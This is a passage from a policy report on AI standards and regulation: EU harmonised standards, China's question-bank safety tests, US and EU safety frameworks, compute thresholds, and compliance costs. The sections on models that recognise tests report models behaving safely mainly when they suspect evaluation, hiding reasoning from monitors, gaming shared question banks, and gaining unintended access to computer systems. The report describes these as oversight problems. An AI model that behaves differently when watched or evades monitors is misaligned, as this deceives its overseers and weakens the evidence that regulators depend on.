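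Suppose a résumé screener often rejects qualified applicants with disabilities, but few of them find out. The applicants lose jobs, while the employer and the vendor face little risk of a lawsuit. Following ISO/IEC 42001 includes assessing the effects of AI on individuals, so a conscientious company would not ignore this harm. But the company has more freedom to decide how to respond than it would under a harmonised standard, which, adamleonsmith points out, may not let providers select from a list of controls as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

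JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Both decisions are good evidence against the strongest form of the lock-in claim. But writing separate European texts probably took longer than adopting international ones, and a company that sells worldwide may now need to follow two standards.

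To reduce that cost, the draft of EN 18286 included notes for organisations that already used ISO/IEC 42001, and annexes that matched its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. A company can therefore reuse some of its procedures, and a vendor can adapt its software for customers who need more than one of these standards.

The market for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may well survive. Most providers will assess their own systems under the AI Act, so customers who want an outside opinion might still ask for an ISO certificate, even though it gives no presumption of conformity. After December 2027, European buyers may treat the certificate only as a sign of good management, which is its intended purpose, or they may accept it as proof of compliance with the Act. In the second case, vendors' practice will have given the certificate a role that the Commission refused to give it.

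### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues that technology companies dominate JTC 21 and are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors (*Bias baked in*, 2025). According to the group's figures, reported by Euronews (2025), 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% in total. Almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society representatives made up 9% of the members.

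The Commission cites a different result, from a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group began in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the respondents. The two counts may differ because a consultant could be counted as independent in one and as a corporate representative in the other, or because people who answer a survey about inclusiveness differ from those who don't. The committee's membership list doesn't show whom the experts work for, and the Commission says it has no official statistics, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy.

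Membership is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the work.

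The EU pays for much of this participation. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000 in operating grants, while Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover standards of every kind, not just AI. A Commission evaluation found that the funding offset most of the organisations' costs, but that the length of the process and the expense of taking part still limited their influence.

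The European Commission defends industry's central role, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. This argument is reasonable for standards on logging or cybersecurity but weaker for bias, where the committee has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies appeared to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. The slow progress of the bias standard is consistent with that concern, though the difficulty of the subject would explain it just as well.

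### Secrecy, prices and the Ombudsman's decision

CEN and CENELEC rules keep working documents within the participating organisations. Experts may not reveal who said what in a meeting, or who the speaker works for, without consent. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry but may have to pay to read it. DIN (2026) sells the risk management draft from €173.40. If all seven standards in the table cost that much, the set would cost a company about €1,200. That is very little compared with the cost of the staff time needed to apply them, but it could put off a student, a small charity or a rejected applicant who wants to know what the standard requires.

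Citizens have more rights to see a harmonised standard once it has been cited than while it is being drafted, when they could still influence it. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that cited harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, which since October should include EN 18286. It argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

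Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. It also wanted the public interest to be better represented, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those groups bar experts with conflicts of interest. The same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21. This is a good reason to let such companies take part, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which ones did.

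CEN and CENELEC replied through the Commission, pointing to their published rules and to the enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national members. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is the most important of these safeguards, but the October 2025 measures weakened it.

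The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho urged the Commission to use the means available to it to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

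The suggestions don't bind the Commission, which regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as matters for those bodies to decide. It has more scope to change the law they work under. The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Lawmakers could use the regulation to require standards bodies to disclose experts' affiliations and publish drafts free of charge, though probably too late for the first versions of most of the AI standards.

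## Tests and safety frameworks for general-purpose models

Governments have found two ways to regulate general-purpose models without harmonised standards. China tells companies which tests to run and what score to reach. California, New York, Illinois and the EU rely mostly on safety frameworks, in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Officials can check a score more easily than a framework, but a developer can improve its framework without waiting for anyone else.

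### China's question banks

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a document that set out a test for meeting this requirement. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as the standard for that assessment.

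TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight concern political or illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply only to sensitive services such as medical information. A company then has to pass these tests:

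| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
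| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords. It should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. It can't train on any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content.

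The 90% pass mark applies to the test as a whole, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one risk. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 questions on promoting terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would still score 97.5% if its other answers were safe, and one that failed completely on four such risks could still pass with 90%. Companies also build their own banks, so two models with the same score may have answered questions of very different difficulty.

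### What changed and what stayed

The figures for keywords and question banks first appeared in a draft of October 2023. The 2024 version kept them, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect in November 2025 with the same figures and pass marks.

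The committee kept the numbers in its template but was evidently willing to revise other parts. The 2025 standard requires companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device, merges separate keyword and software tests into one, and drops a duty to assess the supply of chips and software.

The standard weakened the formal status of the bank sizes and refusal rates by moving them to an appendix "for reference", while the main text keeps the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on bad training data. The move changes little for the sizes, which the 2024 document had already phrased as recommendations. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance site, lists the whole standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard supports the filing process that a public service must complete, so a company that ignored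 it would be taking a risk.

Under the 2024 document, a company with a better method could depart from a requirement if it proved that its own measure was equally safe. But it still had to record the result as "does not conform", and could then claim only to have met the requirements in part. This exception covered the company's safeguards and question banks, but not the pass marks. The main requirements of the 2025 standard don't include the exception.

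The template also suits companies that sell tests. By the end of 2024, China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, all of which needed similar, regularly updated keywords and questions. A seller could build one bank and sell it to many customers. TC260 explicitly let companies hire outside assessors. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard included AI developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the security companies Topsec and Qihoo 360, and the AI testing company RealAI. Their involvement doesn't show that they kept the figures to protect sales, since the figures are older than any product built on them.

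Developers can train their models on shared question banks, so a model's score could rise simply because it had learned the answers. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, but its main requirements don't say that the final test must use different questions.

The test also barely covers the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. The 2024 document included a warning to companies about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but no test for any of these. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit the warning. China covers such dangers in a separate governance framework, so a company's 90% score almost entirely measures whether content is acceptable.

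### How company policies became law

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. For example, a developer may decide that any model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs stronger protection. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better security against theft, before releasing the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

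California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned the promise to publish and follow a safety framework into a legal duty for developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

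The EU has a similar template in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice. Its wording is more specific than California's, but much less so than China's:

| | China's 2025 standard | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | 31 kinds of content | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons, serious crime or loss of control | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
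| Tests | Question banks, keywords and software that classifies text | The developer's choice | State-of-the-art tests, with examples |
| Pass mark | 90% | The developer's choice | The developer's choice, with reasons |
| Outside assessors | Optional | The framework must describe the developer's approach | Required, with exceptions |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The developer can't make materially false statements about these risks, but it can comply with the law using a weak framework if it describes the framework honestly and follows it. The EU code's examples of tests include question sets, attacks by testers, and studies comparing what people can do with and without the model. Developers may use other methods, and the code's introduction says regulators should recognise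 those that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company with a better test therefore has a stronger position under the EU code than it had under China's 2024 document.

Just Security suggests judging an AI rule by whether a regulator can measure compliance against something other than the company's own choices. China's template clearly passes, SB 53 mostly fails, and the EU code is in between. Just Security warns that where no standard exists, a company's own documentation tends to become the working meaning of the law, and that the first court cases will probably refer to it. Legal endogeneity could therefore occur without a vendor. In California it could also spread between developers, because a framework must explain how the developer uses industry best practices.

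Open-ended rules can gain checklists later. The EU code requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, about 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a detailed checklist for assigning them.

Developers can revise their own frameworks much faster than a committee can. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, and removed it from the plan 13 days later. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided it had succeeded.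 Illinois's audits would be most useful for checking claims like this, if auditors examine the evidence as well as the paperwork.

### Why compute thresholds date

Lawmakers need some way to decide which models these duties cover, and they have mostly used the number of calculations needed to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs the strictest safeguards, above $10^{25}$ calculations. SB 53 covers models above $10^{26}$. For a typical language model, the total is roughly

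$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and $D$ is the number of words and word fragments it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, so the EU's threshold covers it and California's does not.

A compute threshold lets developers work out the total before training begins and prepare for their duties. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. A US executive order used the $10^{26}$ figure in October 2023. If the trend has continued, matching a model that took $10^{26}$ calculations to train then would now take only about $4 \times 10^{24}$, which is below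 both thresholds.

The count also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer a question, although many models perform better when they work on a problem for longer. Small models can gain abilities by training on a larger model's answers, so a fixed threshold can miss some of the most capable ones. It can also cover too many models, because cheaper chips bring more of them above it, including some that are no longer unusual. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025.

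Replacing the compute threshold would be easy, since hardly any software or staff training depends on it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, though it could also exempt a well-funded developer that has built a dangerous model and sold little. China's standard avoids the problem of setting a threshold because it applies to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute was used to train their models.

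### Models that recognise tests

Most of these rules rely on what a model does during a test, which is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources to see whether models could tell tests from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then.

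Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, but it could then raise the pass rate a lot. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 30% of risky questions in ordinary use, but answers safely whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of the test questions, it will give unsafe answers to only 9% and pass China's test. A larger question bank would only make the misleading 9% figure more precise.

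In 2025, Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. The model sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a reasonable way to find out what it was thinking, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, therefore wants to monitor the activity inside models directly.

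The Jacobian lens can help investigators check whether a model suspected it was being tested. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The lens estimates how small changes in one layer's numbers would affect the words the model later produces, averages these estimates over many texts, and uses the result to translate the layer's activity into words. If a model behaved well in an exercise but the lens kept showing words such as "test" or "fake", investigators would have reason to doubt the result.

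Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's internal activity into clusters and mostly ignores those that translate badly. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

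### Which rules would accept the new evidence

China's 90% pass mark doesn't take into account evidence from inside a model. Even if a company showed that its model behaved well only because it recognised the test, the score would be the same. The standard's new rule on backdoors is more promising for the use of internal evidence. Ordinary questions rarely find a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger, and the standard doesn't prescribe a method for finding one, so a company could use internal monitoring.

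The EU code would accept such evidence more readily. Its examples of tests don't include reading a model's internal activity, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the code also asks developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. If these monitors become part of the state of the art, a developer that ignored them might have to explain why. SB 53 lets developers choose whether to include internal monitoring in their frameworks.

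SB 53 could also unintentionally discourage better monitoring. It requires developers to report cases in which a model in real use deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company with good internal monitors would probably find and report more of these cases than a company without them. If regulators treated a high count as a sign of a dangerous developer, they would be punishing the company with better monitoring.

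Requiring a particular monitor now would be premature. The Jacobian lens and its improved version both appeared in 2026, so a rule that named the first would already be out of date. A pass mark for monitors would be worse, because developers could train a model until the monitor stopped showing anything alarming, whether or not the model's aims had changed. Outsiders would also struggle to check the result without access to the model's internal activity, which companies guard closely. For now, requiring developers to disclose their monitor results would be safer than requiring a good score.

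### The White House accord

The newest American template leaves even more to companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord also covers models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents.

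The dates for the companies' pledges came in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

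The companies appear to be writing the standards. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and the accord commits the signatories to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a government working group on the accord. They could influence the standards, but their task force gave itself until about 12 February to settle the government's approach to AI, nearly two weeks after the companies' deadline. Trump has also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre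 expansion* (2026). Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit a model or what makes an auditor independent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises this omission. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omission does matter, because a company could hire specialists who attack its models or accountants who check whether staff followed procedures, and these audits would produce very different evidence. Desai also mentions a new product that combines SOC 2, the security report that Delve sold, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Companies with less than a month to hire an auditor may well choose something familiar like this. The repeated tests would make it better than a SOC 2 report alone, though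 a model might still recognise that it was being tested.

The deadlines require companies to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against, so some auditors may help write the standards they later apply. Desai warns that an auditor who helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively. The standards could also gain legal weight quite soon, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use industry best practices. If all six companies agree on the same minimum, it will be an obvious practice for them to cite.

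## Whether compliance work displaces better methods

According to the displacement part of the lock-in claim, some companies stop running their own tougher tests after they hire a familiar kind of auditor to meet a deadline. Required work could use up their money or staff time, lawyers could advise against methods the rules don't name, and researchers could turn to whatever the rules measure.

Displacement should be measured against what each firm would have done without the rule. Suppose a law makes every firm spend $60,000 a year on documentation. A firm that was spending $100,000 on tests cuts this to $70,000. Its total spending rises to $130,000, but the law has displaced $30,000 of testing. Another firm, which was spending nothing, loses no testing. A survey of total budgets would show an increase at both firms but would not show that the first had cut its testing.

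### Money

To measure displacement in budgets, researchers would need each firm's spending on required and optional methods before and after a rule took effect, and the same figures for similar firms that the rule doesn't cover. The data on American hospitals come fairly close, because they include detailed records of both security products and data breaches.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security that hospitals bought before a breach with security they bought in response to one. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) gives the sample as 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that bought security in advance had fewer failures, but the benefit was smaller where a law applied. When the analysis used estimated costs, each extra unit of advance spending was associated with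 a 4% lower risk of failure without a law and a 1% lower risk with one.

This could be displacement, if hospitals under a law bought what it required instead of what their own risks called for. But in the same analysis, a hospital with no advance spending had only about a fifth as much risk under a law as without one. If the law had already made hospitals fix their easiest problems, further spending would achieve less.

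*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) compared German firms whose managers said that data protection rules affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers reported no effect. After 2018, the affected firms' share of sales from improved or imitated products rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share from entirely new products fell by 0.9 points. Total innovation did not change significantly. Blind and colleagues think that compliance used up resources the firms needed for more ambitious work.

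They measured sales, however, not how firms divided their budgets. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review, Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that some of the "improved" products were old ones altered to comply. They conclude that the GDPR has hurt innovation on balance. They cite surveys by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, in which 14% of companies said in 2019 that the GDPR had caused an innovation project to fail or kept them from trying one. In every survey since 2020, at least 56% have said so. But some of these may have been projects that the law was meant to stop, and abandoned products don't show that compliance work displaces safety tests.

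The evidence on AI safety budgets is less direct. Responsible AI staff cite regulation to win funding, but that concerns only the total.

### Staff time

Compliance can also take up the time of the people who know most about a system's weaknesses. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) studied three American computer security standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. One organisation they worked with had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. At New York City's cyber command, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit. Power companies often spend a year preparing for an audit that lasts a week.

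Some of the time spent on compliance goes into real improvements. Before a payment-card inspection, companies typically assign one or two people full-time for 30 to 40 days to finish fixing known weaknesses. They might never fix these weaknesses without the inspection, but having a set date also gives them a reason to wait.

The hours would be easier to justify if full compliance made an organisation secure. Six researchers therefore read the standards line by line, looking for problems that would remain if an organisation followed every instruction exactly. They then asked four compliance experts to check a selection, giving priority to the most serious:

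| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. The tax standard required regular password changes, which forced organisations to make a worse choice than they might have made alone. But the researchers read each standard in isolation, and the grid expert pointed out that related standards covered some of the gaps. The study also didn't compare compliant organisations with similar non-compliant ones, so it can't show that the standards made anyone less secure overall.

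The same study includes evidence that a heavy compliance load doesn't stop a capable team from doing more than the rules require. New York City's cyber command had a board that reviewed every software change and a system that alerted staff to any new device, neither of which the tax standard required. These measures dealt with some of the problems the researchers had found.

These figures cover security staff, not people who govern AI. An equivalent study would need AI teams' time records, sorted by whether a rule required each task. The effect probably varies a lot between templates. New York's impact ratio takes little of an employer's time, especially if the vendor arranges the audit. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, is likely to take far more.

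### Fear of legal trouble

A firm may also reject a better method because it would have to defend that method in court. Ohio law gives firms a reason to think this way about security. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, explains that a 2018 statute shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they use appropriate controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm $2 million in repairs and lost business and another $5 million in lawsuits. One method gives the firm legal protection from those lawsuits and leaves a 4% chance of a breach each year, so the expected annual cost is $80,000. A better method lowers the chance to 3% but gives no legal protection, so the expected cost is $210,000. The firm will choose the weaker method. Using both would lower the expected cost to $60,000, but this is worthwhile only if adding the better method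 costs less than $20,000 a year.

Legal protection as broad as Ohio's may well cover better methods too. A law that protects only one named test is more likely to displace them. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the methods firms use in states with and without such laws, or by asking lawyers which tests they have advised clients not to run.

Penalties can discourage extra work even when a rule allows it. The payment-card standard that Stevens and colleagues examined required auditors to make additional checks on two kinds of monitoring, but only if a company had them, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not having the monitoring. The grid expert, who had helped to write the power industry's standards, described a more serious case. The maximum fine was $1 million a day, and companies could be fined even for violations they reported themselves, so a company that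 looked harder for weaknesses risked being fined for what it found. Many were also unwilling to collect their security logs on a separate system, partly because that system could itself lead to penalties.

Fear of liability may also influence the choice of supplier. Johnson and Shriver (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites as GDPR enforcement began. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15%, and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Johnson and Shriver suggest that websites may have expected large vendors to comply better, though these vendors may also have had better products. By the end of 2018, the sites were using as many vendors as before, possibly because they had stopped expecting fines.

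In AI hiring, it would be hard to separate the audit template's influence from employers' fear of creating evidence for a plaintiff. That fear would discourage error-rate tests even if New York had no bias-audit law. The clearest sign of displacement would be an employer whose lawyers had accepted error-rate tests before the law existed, but who then cancelled them because the law required only the impact ratio.

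### What researchers and inventors work on

Privacy law offers good evidence that regulation can redirect research. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data each method needed. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) reports that after the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents for data-saving methods and fewer for data-intensive ones. AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen overall, while established firms strengthened their position.

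It is less clear whether the GDPR led to more privacy technology. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study that found more research and patenting in this area but no change in the total number of patents. They also credit the GDPR with creating a new compliance software industry, though much of it seems to have developed in America. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used a database of 4.7 million European patent applications and found that the EU's privacy patents had fallen relative to those of comparison countries, while the number of high-quality ones had risen. Fewer but better inventions could be a good result. However, a patent doesn't show that anyone used the invention or had more privacy because of it.

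New firms are a likely source of better methods, and the GDPR seems to have hurt them. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, reviewed 31 studies, several of them working papers, and concluded that modest gains in privacy had come at a substantial cost, especially to small firms. One study found that monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States. Another found that the number of new apps entering Google's store fell by half, though critics replied that the data couldn't isolate the GDPR's effect. Some of the missing firms might have invented better ways to protect privacy, but the studies didn't measure this.

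The closest example of displacement in Yun's review is a study of 276 German financial technology companies. After the GDPR, their privacy statements became longer and harder to read and used more standard wording. The companies seem to have protected themselves with legal language rather than giving the clear explanations that the GDPR requires.

This evidence applies only partly to AI templates. The GDPR requires companies to use less personal data but mostly leaves the method to them, so inventors could profit from finding a new one. A rule that prescribes a single metric gives them no such incentive. Researchers could test whether AI research follows regulated metrics by counting papers on the impact ratio and on alternative measures before and after New York's law, and comparing the trend with a field that has no required metric.

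The earlier history of fairness research is mildly reassuring. Computer scientists kept working on error rates and calibration after some of them turned the four-fifths rule into a formula, so the official metric didn't displace other measures, at least among researchers.

### The tools available to AI teams

Compliance work can displace a better method only if that method exists and works. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies 226 practical tools in the research literature, excluding abstract principles and very narrow techniques. Only 82 of these (36.3%) came with any evidence that people could use them or that they worked. The review counted even hypothetical case studies as evidence, so the share with proven benefits must be smaller.

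The validated tools were mostly for technical staff:

| Who the tool is for | Share of validated tools | Stage of work | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% | Building the model | 59.8% |
| Designers | 53.7% | Testing | 47.6% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% | Monitoring after release | 26.8% |
| End users | 11.0% | Putting the system into use | 23.2% |
| Affected communities | 9.8% | Deciding whether AI is worthwhile | 17.1% |

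Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier review of audit tools by Ojewale and colleagues that found the same emphasis on technical work. Many of the tools in that review had no obvious input from practitioners or from the people AI systems affect.

Researchers' tools are concentrated in model building, and relatively few help an organisation monitor a system after release. Researchers therefore don't seem to have simply followed the compliance market, which sells managers a lot of questionnaires and checklists. Only two of the validated tools, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for auditors and Microsoft's fairness checklist, covered every stage. Both consist largely of questions, so a checklist can have a much wider scope than a technical test.

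The lack of validation makes displacement harder to prove. If a monitoring tool is untested, nobody can show that a firm lost anything by completing a compliance form instead. The forms also need testing. Researchers could give similar teams either a required template or a rival method, then count how many known faults each team found.

### Laggards and leaders

Many firms would do little or no safety work unless a rule required it, so even a mediocre template may be an improvement for them. The best evidence again comes from hospitals. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance significantly improved actual security where security operations were immature but had no effect where they were mature.

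The result for mature hospitals only weakly supports displacement. If compliance had pushed out better work, the hospitals' security should have worsened. They may still have wasted money on compliance, but they apparently kept enough other protections to avoid harm.

The benefits of certification can also level off quickly. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared hospitals that had certified their use of electronic records under a federal programme with similar hospitals that had not. The certified hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose before falling, perhaps because staff needed time to learn the new systems.

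Organisations that lag behind in security don't always benefit from buying security products. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Security spending reduced breaches over time in hospitals that made new practices part of their daily work, but not in those that adopted them mainly for appearance. The latter were more often small, for-profit or part of small hospital groups. The researchers inferred which hospitals belonged to each group from breach patterns and hospital characteristics, without observing how staff worked, so the explanation is less certain than the difference in results.

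Many AI users probably resemble the immature hospitals. Few of the New York employers who posted no bias audit likely had a better one to abandon. Cookie banners show a similar pattern, since buying one from a consent platform seems to help a little.

Compliance work could displace more at leading AI developers, because they were testing for dangerous abilities before any law required it. But California's law and the EU code let them choose their own tests, so these rules could displace better methods mainly by taking up staff time. China's standard has fixed tests and frequent updates, which put more pressure on a developer with a small testing team. In hiring, displacement would most likely show up at employers that had already checked whether their tests predicted job performance. If those employers stop checking, New York's narrower audit might be the cause, but so might the federal government's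 retreat from the 1978 Guidelines.

Researchers have a better opportunity to measure displacement in Europe, because the duties for most high-risk AI systems don't begin until December 2027. They could record which tests providers run now, how long those tests take and what they cost, then repeat the survey after the duties begin. Without the first survey, they couldn't tell a firm that gave up a good test from one that never used it. They would also need to survey providers of similar systems outside the EU for comparison.

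## When to set standards and how to keep them revisable

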